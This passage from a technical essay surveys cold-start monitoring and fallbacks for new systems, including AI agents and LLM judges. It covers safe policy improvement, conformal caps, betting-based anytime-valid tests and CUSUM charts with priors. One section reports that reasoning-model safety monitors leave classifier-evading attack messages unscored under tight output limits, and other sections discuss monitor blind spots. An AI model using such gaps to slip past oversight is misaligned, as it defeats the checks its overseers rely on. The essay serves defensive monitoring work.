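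If no pair qualifies, the software sets the lower threshold to minus infinity and the upper one to plus infinity, so every image goes to the expert. The conformal check described earlier also had an infinite threshold when data were short, but its result was "pass", whereas the result here is "not judged". The cameras take a picture every one to five minutes, so the expert would get 12 to 60 an hour from each camera. That is a lot of work, though one person could do it for a while.

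### Keeping the old version where data are scarce

The fallback does not have to take over the whole system. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, keep the old version only in situations with too little data. They work with policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. The "baseline" in their title is the old policy. Their method uses a log of past decisions and their results:

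1. Count how often each action appears in the log for each situation.
2. If the count is below a set minimum, give the action the same probability as under the old policy.
3. In each situation, give all the remaining probability to the action with the best estimated result among those with enough data.

Suppose the old policy chooses three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the third has too few entries. The new policy still chooses the third action 20% of the time and chooses the better of the first two the other 80%. An agent could use this rule to handle common requests in a new way and rare ones as before.

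Like the bypass, the method uses a minimum count, but a low count now keeps the old behaviour in place. The choice of minimum is still largely a matter of experience. Laroche and colleagues give a formula for the number of log entries that every action in every situation would need for a guarantee without any fallback:

*N* = 8*V*² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2*SA* × 2^*S* / δ)

Here *S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and *V* the largest possible total reward. ζ is the loss the user will tolerate, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and γ is a discount that reduces the weight of later rewards. One of their experiments used a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, a maximum reward of 1 and a γ of 0.95. For a tolerated loss of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, the formula requires about 8.2 million entries for each move on each square. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe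 Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls the data needed for such a guarantee substantial, and presents the method of Laroche and colleagues as a practical alternative.

Their method also has a guarantee, but it is very weak at the minimum counts they used in practice. With a minimum count of 20, it allows a loss of more than 100 on a grid where the highest possible reward is 1. The support for such small counts therefore comes from the experiments.

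Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment on 100,000 random logs and averaged the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, ordinary learning sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large logs, because some moves appeared only once or twice and happened to turn out well. A variant of the new method, which is also allowed to make rare actions less likely, stayed above the old policy's level, but it has no formal guarantee of safety.

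In random environments where the old policy was only slightly better than chance, ordinary learning got better results than the new method and was also safer. The new method was too cautious when the log was small. When the old policy was very good, however, only the new method remained safe in the worst 1% of runs. An operator should therefore check how good the old version was before choosing it as a fallback.

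Counting is also difficult when situations seldom repeat. *Deep SPI* (2025) argues that standard methods of safe policy improvement are poorly suited to complex settings such as images, where no log is likely to contain every combination of situation and action. Conversational agents have the same problem. If every conversation is new, every count stays close to zero and the agent never stops using the old version. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues addressed this by also counting similar situations, giving closer ones more weight. With a minimum count of 8 or more, the new policy beat the old one both on average and in the worst tenth of runs. For conversations, someone would have to define similarity, and a poor definition could end the restriction too early. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce the data needed by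 using known structure in the environment.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that chooses between two treatments for each patient and decides when to abstain without counting samples. It finds the policy that does best on half of the data, collects the others that do nearly as well, and abstains for patients on whom they disagree with the best one. It then uses the other half to choose among these abstaining policies. With little data, many policies do nearly as well as the best, so there is more room for disagreement.

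With abstention, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients, rather than at the usual rate of 1/√*n*. A hundredfold increase in data reduces the bound on the shortfall by a factor of about 100 instead of 10. But the faster rate assumes that abstaining is worth slightly more than choosing a treatment at random. The smaller this advantage, the weaker the guarantee, so the result is of little use to an operator whose fallback is no better than a random choice.

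### Limiting how far a new version may depart from the old

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the old version's records to decide how much freedom the new one gets. The method caps the probability of each action at a multiple of its probability under the old version, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose the old version deletes a file in 1% of cases and the new one would do so in 10%. If the cap is twice the old probability, deletion gets 2% and leaving the file alone gets 90%. After rescaling, the capped version deletes the file in about 2.2% of cases.

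To choose the cap, the method estimates how much harm the capped model would do. It weights each action in the old model's log by the action's probability under the capped model divided by its probability under the old one. In this example, a logged deletion has a weight of about 2.2. The method also adds one imaginary action with the greatest possible harm and the greatest possible weight. It starts with the strictest cap and loosens it step by step until the estimated harm would exceed the operator's limit. If even the strictest cap fails, the old model stays in use.

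Because of the imaginary action, the method needs a minimum number of logged actions. If the log contains *n* actions, all harmless, the estimate for the unchanged old model is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 logged actions. With the cap in the example, the estimate is about 2.2/(*n* + 2.2), and the minimum rises to about 215. The new model can therefore get more freedom as the log grows, even if it has never acted.

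The guarantee holds only on average over situations, so it cannot show that a particular action is safe. It also assumes that the situations do not change, and it allows some excess harm if a single record can shift the chosen cap. The operator also needs a safe old policy and the probabilities that both policies give to each action. Some companies use a language model through a provider that does not disclose these probabilities.

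Prinster and colleagues tried the method on a synthetic version of biological sequence design. Without a cap, the share of unusable sequences rose above 80%. With moderate caps, the search found slightly better sequences than without one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. But these caps corresponded to risk limits above 60%. An unusable sequence in a simulation does little harm, so the experiment is better evidence about efficiency than about how well the method would work at a 1% limit on serious harm.

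Other methods make a single decision about whether to replace the old version. In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues described Seldonian algorithms, in which the user defines undesirable behaviour, how much of it is acceptable, and the confidence required. The algorithm chooses a candidate with part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm may return "no solution found". For an agent with a 5% limit on harm and 95% confidence, the candidate needs at least 59 harmless actions to pass the test. With only 30, the algorithm must return "no solution found" even if the model is perfect.

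*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that generate several answers and pick the one with the highest rating. The model falls back to a single answer unless the estimated improvement from generating more is still positive after allowing for sampling error. The guarantee that this does no harm is asymptotic, meaning it holds as the sample becomes very large. At start-up, when there are few samples, the operator therefore relies more on the rule being conservative than on the guarantee.

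### Fixed limits and limited traffic

A fixed limit is useful when there is no old version. AdaGC, a 2025 method for training language models, learns separate limits for different parts of the gradient but applies a single fixed limit during its warm-up period, while ZClip leaves the first gradients unchanged. A fixed limit of 1.0 shortens some harmless gradients, but it also shrinks a gradient of length 50 to 1.0. An agent's operator could likewise limit the damage by allowing ten messages an hour and no deletions until the check has enough data, though such limits will sometimes be wrong.

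Operators can also release a new version to a small share of traffic and leave the rest to the old version, but this helps less than they might expect. If a check needs 61 reviewed actions to detect a fault, a faulty agent will take about six harmful actions in that time whether it handles 1% of the traffic or all of it, though with a smaller share they will be spread over a longer period.

Restricting the system limits the harm it can do when reviews come late. Suppose the service handles 10,000 actions a day and reviewers need a day to label them. A faulty agent on full traffic would take about 1,000 harmful actions before the first labels arrive, compared with about 10 on 1% of the traffic. The operator should choose the 1% at random, because a trial on the company's own staff may reveal little about how the agent behaves with customers.

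### When a missing answer looks like a score

These fallbacks won't act if the software turns "not judged" into an ordinary score, as it did in Leong's tests when a tight output limit left reasoning models with empty replies. This failure may be more common for attacks than for harmless messages. Leong estimated that OpenAI's o3 model needed a limit of 46 tokens to give valid scores for half of the harmless messages, but 117 tokens to do so for half of the harmful messages with a suffix designed to evade a classifier. An operator who tested only harmless messages might choose a limit of 80 tokens because most of them received valid scores, and most attacks would then go unscored. Leong measured this difference only on o3 and could not separate the effect of harmful content from that of the suffix or the length of the message.

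A safer check gives missing data its own answer:

```
if score is missing or sample_count < minimum:
    return "not judged"
```

The program that receives the check's answer should allow an action only when the answer is "safe" and send every other action to the fallback. If it instead blocks an action only when the answer is "unsafe", then "not judged" lets everything through, just like the old bypass. The log should also record why the check gave no judgment, because a shortage of samples normally ends by itself, but a token limit that is too low can leave the monitor without a score for as long as it runs.

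### Lost availability and missing data

Critics of restriction point out that most systems are sound, so most of the lost service brings no gain in safety. With the 29-action rule and one faulty model in 100, about 96% of the models that fail the trial are sound. This is nearly the same share of false alarms that supporters of the bypass complain about. Supporters of restriction reply that a failed trial leads to more reviews and a delay, while a bypass exposes users to any fault. This is a good argument for restricting an agent that can delete files, but it is weak for a program that recommends films.

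Human review is also less reliable than the calculation assumes. Someone who sees 99 harmless actions for every harmful one may start approving actions out of habit. If the reviewer notices only half of the harmful actions, a faulty agent's chance of passing the 29-action trial rises from 4.7% to 0.95²⁹, or 23%.

Another objection is that a system can't produce the data needed to release it if it never runs. This is true of a complete shutdown, but most of the methods above keep something running. Prinster and colleagues use the old policy's records, and a limited release collects data from the new system itself. An operator can also run the new version in parallel with the old one, so that reviewers see what it would have done but none of its actions take effect. This is safe, but it cannot show what those actions would have led to, because when the two versions select different actions,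 the next situation results from the old version's action.

Data from a restricted system also cover only what the system was allowed to do. An agent without permission to delete files can complete 1,000 harmless actions and reveal almost nothing about how it would use that permission. The operator would do better to grant permissions one at a time, each with its own trial, starting with actions that are easy to undo.

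A fallback can also be more dangerous than the system it replaces. If a new version closes a security hole, keeping the old one for another week leaves the hole open that long. Some systems, such as the flight controls of an aircraft in the air, have no safe way to stop. In those cases the operator needs to test the fallback before start-up, or find a check that can detect large faults from the first few samples.

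## The case for testing from the first sample

A check can also start with the first sample. Supporters accept that a few samples prove little, but they see no reason to ignore the evidence those samples give. In the running example, a sound model, with a harm rate of 1%, produces two or more harmful actions among its first five in about 1 in 1,000 start-ups. A faulty model, with a rate of 10%, does so in about 81 in 1,000. An operator who sees this has good reason to step in, even though the sample count is far below 30.

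An ordinary test limits false alarms only for a single look. Suppose the operator checks the agent in batches of 30 actions and raises an alarm at two or more harmful ones. A sound model has a 3.6% chance of setting off a false alarm in any one batch and a 52% chance of setting off at least one over 20 batches. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that someone who tests a stable model every day at a 5% threshold will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year.

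An anytime-valid test has a threshold high enough to account for repeated looks at the data. Its stated false-alarm probability holds at any sample size, however often the operator looks, so no period has to be exempt from testing.

### A check that bets against the model

The simplest test of this kind works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it, at each action, on the model being faulty. The payoff is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed action under a faulty model divided by its probability under a sound one:

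- After a harmful action, multiply the wealth by 0.10/0.01 = 10.
- After a harmless action, multiply it by 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.909.
- Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

If the model is sound, each bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1. If the gambler stops when the wealth reaches 20, the average wealth over many sound models never rises above 1. But if the wealth reached 20 for more than 5% of these models, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, because wealth is never negative. So a sound model has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, however long it runs. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For a false-alarm probability of α, the threshold is 1/α.

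If the model is faulty, the wealth tends to grow. The average change in its logarithm per action is

0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln 0.909 ≈ 0.144

For the wealth to reach 20, its logarithm has to rise by ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.144 gives an expected delay of about 21 actions. This is Wald's approximation, which assumes that the wealth stops at exactly 20. But only a harmful action can set off the alarm, and it multiplies the wealth by ten, so the wealth usually overshoots 20. An exact calculation gives an average delay of about 27 actions, although half of the faulty models trigger the alarm by action 17. The overshoot also lowers the false alarm rate to about 2.3%, below the inequality's limit.

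These figures weaken the argument for the bypass considerably. If one new model in 100 is faulty, 1,000 start-ups lead to about 23 false alarms and, eventually, 10 true ones. The operator then investigates just over two sound models for each faulty one, compared with about 15 under the rule that raised an alarm after any harmful action among the first ten. A faulty model takes about 2.7 harmful actions on average before the alarm, or 5.7 if the operator starts the same test only after the first 30 actions.

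### Bets when the rates are uncertain

The calculation assumes that the operator knows both harm rates. If the guess about the faulty model's rate is wrong, the guarantee against false alarms still holds, but the test may miss the fault. By Wald's approximation, it takes about 122 actions to detect a model that does harm in 5% of its actions. Below a rate of about 4%, the wealth tends to shrink, and the test may never raise an alarm.

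The operator can reduce this problem by splitting the starting money between several bets. With half on a harm rate of 10% and half on 3%, the test detects a 10% fault after about 26 actions instead of 21. It also detects a 3% fault, after about 280 actions.

A wrong guess about the sound model is more serious, because the guarantee depends on that guess. If a sound model actually does harm in 2% of its actions, the average multiplier is 1.09, so the bets favour the gambler. The bound on false alarms then rises from 5% to about 20%.

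Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, handle this uncertainty with a range of models that might be correct. They allow a bet only if its average payoff is at most 1 under every model in the range. In one example, a model predicts that a moving agent reaches its intended square with a probability between 65% and 85%. They allow a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 when the agent succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails, because its average payoff is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If wind pushes the true probability up to 95%, the average payoff rises to 1.065.

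The operator of the agent could likewise count any harm rate up to 2% as sound. The multipliers then become 5 and 0.918, and the expected delay rises from about 21 actions to 36. The longer delay seems reasonable when nobody knows the normal rate exactly. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of such models and any monitor with a valid false-alarm bound, some betting monitor with the same bound raises the alarm at least as early.

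A fault may also begin later, for example after an update. By then the gambler's wealth may be too small to detect it quickly. After 1,000 actions by a sound model, almost nothing is left, and recovering once a fault begins takes more than 500 further actions. Farran avoids this by holding back part of the money for bets that start later. Half is bet on a fault starting at the first observation, a sixth on one starting at the second, a twelfth on one starting at the third, and so on, with shares that add up to 1. In the agent example, a fault starting after 1,000 actions would then take at most about 116 further actions to detect, and a fault present from the start would take about 26.

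### Learning the baseline during the test

For many readings, such as temperatures or response times, nobody knows the normal level beforehand. In 1987, Hawkins proposed a control chart that estimates it during the test, the self-starting CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, describes the standard version for normally distributed readings:

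1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of all earlier readings.
2. Subtract this mean from the new reading and divide by this standard deviation.
3. Correct the result for the small sample. With *n* earlier readings, multiply it by √(*n*/(*n* + 1)), find its position in Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, and convert this position into the matching value *U* of a standard normal distribution.
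4. Update the running sum: *C*new = max(0, *C*old + *U* − *k*). The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from adding up, and a second sum tracks downward shifts.
5. Raise an alarm if the sum passes a fixed limit.

The correction in step 3 makes the scores of early readings less extreme. Suppose the first three readings are 10, 12 and 11, so the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1. A fourth reading of 14 is three standard deviations above the mean, but the correction gives it a *U* of only about 1.5. After 30 earlier readings with the same mean and spread, *U* would be about 2.7. The chart can therefore score the third reading without treating an estimate from two readings as exact.

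Bourazas simulated 10,000 sequences for each of many cases and set the limits to give an average run length of 370 when nothing was wrong. The table shows the average number of readings between a shift in the mean and the alarm, with *k* at 0.25.

| Normal readings before the shift | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 289 | 140 | 12 |
| 20 | 208 | 36 | 6 |
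| 50 | 91 | 13 | 5 |
| 100 | 46 | 11 | 5 |

After ten normal readings, the chart finds a large shift quickly but is nearly useless for a small one, because its delay of 289 readings is not much shorter than the 370 after which it would raise a false alarm anyway. Engineers conventionally set *k* to half the shift they want to detect, but for a shift of one standard deviation this lengthened the early delay from 140 readings to 237. A Bayesian version that starts from a prior was somewhat faster early on.

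Part of the delay occurs because shifted readings enter the running mean and gradually move the baseline toward the faulty level. If the fault is present from the first reading, the chart has no fault-free readings to compare it with. A betting test with a known harm rate doesn't have this weakness.

### Comparisons with other detectors

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares three tests on a problem companies face when one language model, the judge, scores the output of another. If the scores fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have changed. To tell these apart, Li set aside 200 items that people had already scored. After every fifth item from the product, the current judge scored one of these, and the tests tracked the gap between its score and the human one.

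Each condition had 60 streams of 1,200 items, and in the streams with a change, the change came at item 300. The three changes were a real switch to a slightly more lenient model version, a real switch to a stricter prompt, and an artificial drop in the scores. The rolling z-test compared recent gaps with the original average after every observation, using a 5% threshold. Li calls this the industry's default practice. The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations until they pass a limit, which Li set using 60 extra streams without a change. The betting test had a false-alarm limit of 10%. In each cell, the first figure is for chatbot answers and the second is for summaries.

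| Test | False alarms without a change | Detected: lenient version | Detected: strict prompt | Detected: artificial drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% |

The z-test was the fastest of the three, but its alarms were unreliable. On chatbot answers, it raised false alarms in 16 of 60 streams before the judge changed, a period of only about 60 gaps. This happened mainly because the test applied a 5% threshold repeatedly. A z-test with a threshold corrected for repeated looks would have been a fairer comparison.

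The comparison with Page–Hinkley is more impressive because both tests controlled false alarms and the betting test found more of the subtle changes. The betting test still took a median of 498 items to detect the lenient version on chatbot answers. When it used 50 reference items instead of 200, and rescored one only every 20 items, it found this change in 7% of streams.

Li's test also had an advantage that a new system may lack. The original judge had scored all 200 reference items before monitoring began, so the normal gap was known exactly. An operator can do the same for another judge, but this requires human labels and a judge that is trustworthy from the start.

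Farran's detector, PITMonitor, needs no baseline period. It works with models that forecast a probability for every possible outcome, and records where each actual outcome falls in the forecast. An outcome at the 70th percentile gives 0.7. It then ranks each new value among the earlier ones, as conformal calibration does, and bets that some ranks will come up more often than others.

Farran ran PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it, alongside seven detectors from the River library with default settings. Four of the seven raised false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams. PITMonitor raised them in 3.8%, within its 5% limit, and detected the change in 96.2%.

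ADWIN, an older detector that adjusts the length of its window, did better still, with 0.9% false alarms and 99.1% of changes detected. After an abrupt change, its average delay was 27 observations, compared with 77 for PITMonitor. When the change started in one part of the data and spread, the delays were 115 for ADWIN and 1,919 for PITMonitor. The argument for PITMonitor therefore depends on its guarantee. ADWIN's limit on false alarms covers each window separately, so its low rate over 2,500 observations may not hold over 2 million.

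Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, also tested older detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 samples each. DDM, whose default minimum is 30 predictions, raised false alarms on 80% of the streams without a change. Oda found no settings in the range tried that stopped the false alarms for DDM or its relative EDDM, so the usual wait did not solve their problem. A betting version of Oda's own monitor raised no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect changes than repeated ordinary testing. The benchmark is small, though. The main version of the monitor also raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but Oda calculates that its true rate could be as high as about 9%.

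All three comparisons are better evidence about false alarms than about cold starts, because the changes came after 300, 2,500 and 10,000 samples, long after the detectors' start-up period.

### Testing new software releases

In a canary test, a software company tries a new version on a small share of traffic and compares its errors with those of the old version. Lindon and Malek developed anytime-valid tests for such counts at Netflix, described in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*. Error rates rise and fall over the day, so a test that assumes a constant rate could raise a false alarm on a busy evening.

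A test can avoid this by betting on which version the next error will come from. Suppose the new version handles a random 10% of the traffic. If it is as reliable as the old one, it causes 10% of the errors at any hour, even if both versions fail more often in the evening. If it fails three times as often, it causes 25% of them. Each error from the new version multiplies the test's wealth by 2.5, and each error from the old one multiplies it by 0.83. If the new version does fail three times as often, the alarm comes after about 32 errors by Wald's approximation, about 8 of them from the new version.

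With half of the traffic on each version, the alarm comes after about 23 errors, 17 of them from the new version. Giving the new version the smaller share of traffic halves the errors that the faulty release causes, but the test then needs more than twice as many requests. In both cases the old version runs alongside the new one and provides the baseline, so the test needs no record of the new version's past behaviour.

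This works if the old version is still available and errors are easy to count. It can't show whether both versions share a fault.

### Weak evidence in the first samples

The main practical objection is that a valid test can still be weak. In the agent example, the betting test catches 67% of faulty models within the first 30 actions, so about a third get through the usual bypass period without an alarm. The test can never raise an alarm at the first harmful action, because that action brings the wealth to at most 10, which is below the alarm threshold. Even one harmful action may be too many if the agent can delete a customer's only copy of a file.

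Tests with a learned baseline are even weaker. Farran warns that PITMonitor has little sensitivity during roughly its first 100 observations at the default setting, and suggests a warm-start period for anyone who expects an early change. This qualifies the claim that the monitor works from the first observation, because the false-alarm guarantee begins then but useful detection comes later.

A test that allows unlimited looks also loses some power. Group sequential tests allow a limited number of looks and divide the permitted false alarms among them. When a company can estimate the largest sample an experiment will reach, these tests are the most likely to find a real effect, according to Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*. The 61-action trial described earlier is even simpler and has a fixed end. It catches 95% of faulty models by its last action, compared with about 91%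 for the betting test at that point, with the same false-alarm rate of 2.3%. However, the betting test can continue after the trial ends, for as long as the agent runs.

Supporters can reply that low power doesn't justify skipping the check, since a skipped check catches nothing. That is correct, though only a partial argument, and the check usually takes little computing time. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, measured 0.43 milliseconds per step for a monitor on a robot-control model. Their monitor tracks a number that represents how close the robot is to danger and should not rise on average. They need no calibration data because this standard is fixed in advance.

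Cao and colleagues also let the user change the threshold over time. Lowering it in the first steps makes early alarms easier to trigger but raises the bound on false alarms. They calculate this bound, so the operator can decide openly how many extra false alarms an earlier warning is worth. The stronger answer to the objection is to restrict the system while testing it. For example, a person can approve deletions during the first weeks while the test runs on everything else.

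### Streams in which samples depend on one another

A more serious objection concerns the guarantee. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached a betting monitor to software that corrects forecasts while it runs, and an alarm made the software adapt faster. They did 135 runs, covering five sets of real data (including weather, electricity use and road traffic), three forecasting models, three versions of the set-up and three random seeds. The monitor had a false-alarm limit of 5%, so if nothing had changed in the data, about 7 runs should have produced an alarm. All 135 did, and some produced more than 1,000 alarms.

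Real data may contain genuine changes, so some of these alarms could have been correct. Han and Qu therefore ran two controls. When they fed the monitor independent artificial scores, it fired in at most 1 of 60 runs, which suggests that it worked as intended. When they ran the complete forecasting software on artificial data that contained no change, the monitor fired in all 60 runs, each time within the first 67 steps of the test. The guarantee requires exchangeable scores, and the software's scores were not exchangeable even though the data contained no change. The control does not show which part of the software was responsible. For the runs on real data, Han and Qu identify overlap between forecasts as one source of dependence, since each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next.

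An agent's actions can depend on one another too. Suppose a sound model's harmful actions come in pairs because one mistaken command always deletes two files. If 0.5% of actions begin a pair, the overall harm rate is still about 1%. But a pair multiplies the wealth by 100, which sets off the alarm if the pair begins within the first 17 actions. The chance of that is about 8%, already above the promised 5%.

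Defenders of betting tests reply that the guarantee does not require independent samples. For the agent, it requires that a sound model's chance of harm be at most 1% at every action, whatever happened before. Paired deletions break this condition because the second is certain after the first. The operator can restore the condition by counting each command as one event. Kurečka and colleagues also allow the probabilities to change at every step, as long as they stay within the stated range.

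Random selection also helps. Li draws the reference items at random, so the guarantee holds even if the product's own items depend on one another. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* extends anytime-valid methods to time series and to switchback experiments, in which a company alternates between two versions over time. It relies on the experiment's design rather than strong assumptions about the outcomes, but its results are asymptotic, so they are less reassuring with few samples.

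These replies are convincing where the operator controls what the check measures, but they help less with a monitor that scores a system as it learns. Han and Qu tried another family of betting detectors on the same real streams, and these also fired in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

Restarts weaken the guarantee too. As Oda notes, it covers one monitoring period, which ends when the operator resets the test. If an agent restarts every week and each period has a 5% false-alarm risk, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is up to 93%. The operator can instead divide a total risk of 5% over all future restarts, giving restart number *r* a share proportional to 1/*r*². The tenth restart then gets about 0.03%, which requires a threshold of about 3,300 and raises the expected delay from 21 actions to 56.

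The damage in Han and Qu's study came from the response to the alarms. On the weather data, repeated alarms kept one forecasting model's corrections in their fast setting, and at one disturbance the error rose to about 12 times what it was without the monitor. They recommend running the deployed check on fault-free data and counting the alarms before relying on the check. A new system has no such data of its own, so the operator has to use recordings from an older version or a simulation. The count is informative only if the samples in that data depend on one another in much the same way as the new system's samples do.

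## The case for starting from a prior or borrowed data

Recordings from an older version can also give a check its first baseline. Supporters of this approach argue that a new system usually resembles earlier ones. A new version of an agent usually shares most of its software with the last one, and a new pump may come from the same factory as a hundred others. The check can start from what the operator already knows and give that knowledge less weight as the system's own data come in.

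A prior is a probability distribution that represents beliefs about an unknown quantity before the new data arrive. It can be based on earlier versions of the system, similar systems or an expert's estimate.

### How much a prior counts

Suppose an engineer monitors the response time of an online service. Single readings vary around an unknown mean with a known standard deviation σ of 20 milliseconds. Earlier versions had means near 200, so the engineer uses a normal prior with mean μ₀ = 200 and standard deviation σ₀ = 10. After *n* readings with an average of x̄, the updated estimate of the mean is

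μₙ = (*n*x̄/σ² + μ₀/σ₀²) / (*n*/σ² + 1/σ₀²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ² gives a form that is easier to read:

μₙ = (*n*x̄ + *m*μ₀) / (*n* + *m*), where *m* = σ²/σ₀²

The prior has the same effect as *m* imaginary readings averaging μ₀. Here *m* is 400/100, or 4. If the first four real readings average 220, the estimate is 210, halfway between μ₀ and their average. After 36 readings with the same average, it is 218. If an engineer instead claimed to know the mean to within a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, the prior would count as 100 readings, and the estimate would reach 210 only after 100 real readings.

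The weight given to a prior also affects estimates of harm rates. Suppose the old version of an agent did harm in 1% of its actions, and the operator counts this record as 100 imaginary actions, one of them harmful. If three of the new version's first 30 actions are harmful, the estimated rate is 4/130, or 3.1%. If the record counts as 1,000 actions instead, the estimate is 13/1,030, or 1.3%, which is close to the old rate. If an alarm goes off when the estimate passes 5%, a faulty version that does harm in 10% of its actions will typically take about 80 actions to trigger it with the lighter prior and about 800 with the heavier one.

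An operator may want an old log to count as far fewer actions than it contains. Bourazas, Sobas and Tsiamyrtzis (2023), in *Predictive ratio CUSUM (PRC)*, recommend power priors, which multiply the weight of each old record by a number between 0 and 1. At 0.1, a log of 1,000 actions counts as 100, and at 0 the log has no effect on the check.

### Comparing each reading with a prediction

A prior makes it possible to predict the next reading, even the first. The Predictive Control Chart, which Bourazas, Kiagias and Tsiamyrtzis published in 2022, raises an alarm when a reading falls outside the range that the current prediction makes plausible. In lecture slides, Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the limits for a normal process with a known standard deviation. In terms of imaginary readings, they are

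μₙ ± *z* × σ × √(1 + 1/(*n* + *m*))

For a false-alarm rate of 1% per reading, *z* is 2.576. The 1 under the square root represents the ordinary variation of a single reading, and 1/(*n* + *m*) represents the uncertainty about the mean. In the example, the limits for the first reading are 200 ± 58. Without a prior, the chart has no limits until the first reading arrives, and they are then 73 on either side of it. With or without the prior, the distance falls to about 52 once there is a great deal of data. A prior worth only four readings therefore brings the limits close to their final width from the start.

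This chart looks at each reading separately, so it is good at finding a sudden large error but may overlook a small, lasting shift. The Predictive Ratio CUSUM adds up evidence across readings:

1. Make two predictions for the next reading, one for a process that is working normally and one for a process whose mean has shifted by *k* standard deviations.
2. When the reading arrives, divide its probability density under the shifted prediction by its density under the normal one, and take the logarithm.
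3. Add the result to a running sum, and reset the sum to 0 if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum passes a limit set by simulation. Otherwise, use the reading to update both predictions.

With *k* = 1, a first reading of 230 milliseconds adds 0.8 to the sum, because it is about 2.2 times as probable after a shift as before one. A first reading of 200 would subtract 0.4. The sum uses the same likelihood ratios that the betting test multiplies, but the reset keeps it from falling during a long normal period. The reset also removes the betting test's lifetime guarantee, so the limit has to come from simulation.

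### A fault present from the first reading

If a fault is present from the beginning, the self-starting CUSUM has no fault-free readings to compare it with. A prior supplies a baseline, but only for a while. Suppose the service's mean should be 200 but is 220 from the start. Even with a prior, the faulty readings gradually pull the baseline toward 220, which Bourazas calls shift absorption. He advises engineers to react quickly to the first signal and notes that an informative prior can slow the absorption substantially.

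The weight of the prior determines how long the check has. For a fault of one standard deviation and *k* = 1, the average contribution to the running sum is positive only while the prior counts for more than the real readings. With a weight of four, the sum gains on average about 0.9 over the first four readings and then tends to fall. If the limit is 4.5, the check will probably miss the fault. With a weight of 100, the sum reaches 4.5 after about ten readings. A light prior is still enough for a large fault. If the mean is three standard deviations too high, the average contributions pass 4.5 by the third reading. (These figures score the first reading too. The published chart starts its sum with the second.)

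A heavy prior therefore looks attractive if it is right. But if 220 milliseconds is the new version's normal speed, the same readings produce a false alarm. Nobody can tell a harmless change from a fault using the readings alone, so somebody has to investigate why the version is slower.

*Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) describes another way to protect the baseline, using a check that learns a lasting reference state during a calibration period. The check treats departures from this state as temporary, so the process can return to it. This may suit a machine that recovers after a repair, but a new system still needs the calibration period or a substitute for it.

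### Results with good and bad priors

In the 2024 comparison described earlier, Bourazas tested the Predictive Ratio CUSUM without prior information and with a prior carrying as much information as four readings. The table shows the average number of readings from a shift of half a standard deviation to the alarm, with both kinds of chart tuned to that shift.

| Normal readings before the shift | Self-starting CUSUM | Bayesian chart, no prior information | Bayesian chart, prior worth four readings |
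|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 289 | 310 | 266 |
| 20 | 208 | 218 | 183 |
| 50 | 91 | 94 | 82 |
| 100 | 46 | 46 | 43 |

The prior reduced the delay by at most 12% compared with the self-starting chart. After 20 normal readings, it shortened the delay by 25 readings, which is a good result for a prior equivalent to only four. But a delay of 266 readings is still too long to be useful for most safety checks. Without prior information, the Bayesian chart was slightly slower than the self-starting one, so the early gain came from the prior, not the Bayesian method itself.

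Bourazas and colleagues had found a larger advantage in short runs. They simulated 100,000 sequences of 50 readings and set each chart to raise a false alarm in 5% of them. Even without prior information, the Predictive Ratio CUSUM detected more shifts than the self-starting CUSUM in every case they tried. The difference was largest when the shift came after only ten readings. For counts and proportions, this is partly because the self-starting chart converts the data to approximately normal scores, and the approximation can be poor. Adding a prior worth four samples improved early detection further.

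Both studies placed the informative prior exactly on the true values, so they show the benefit of a correct prior but not the harm from a wrong one. *Bayesian EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts Under Different Loss Functions* (2020) varied the prior's mean and variance, and its Bayesian CUSUM performed consistently.

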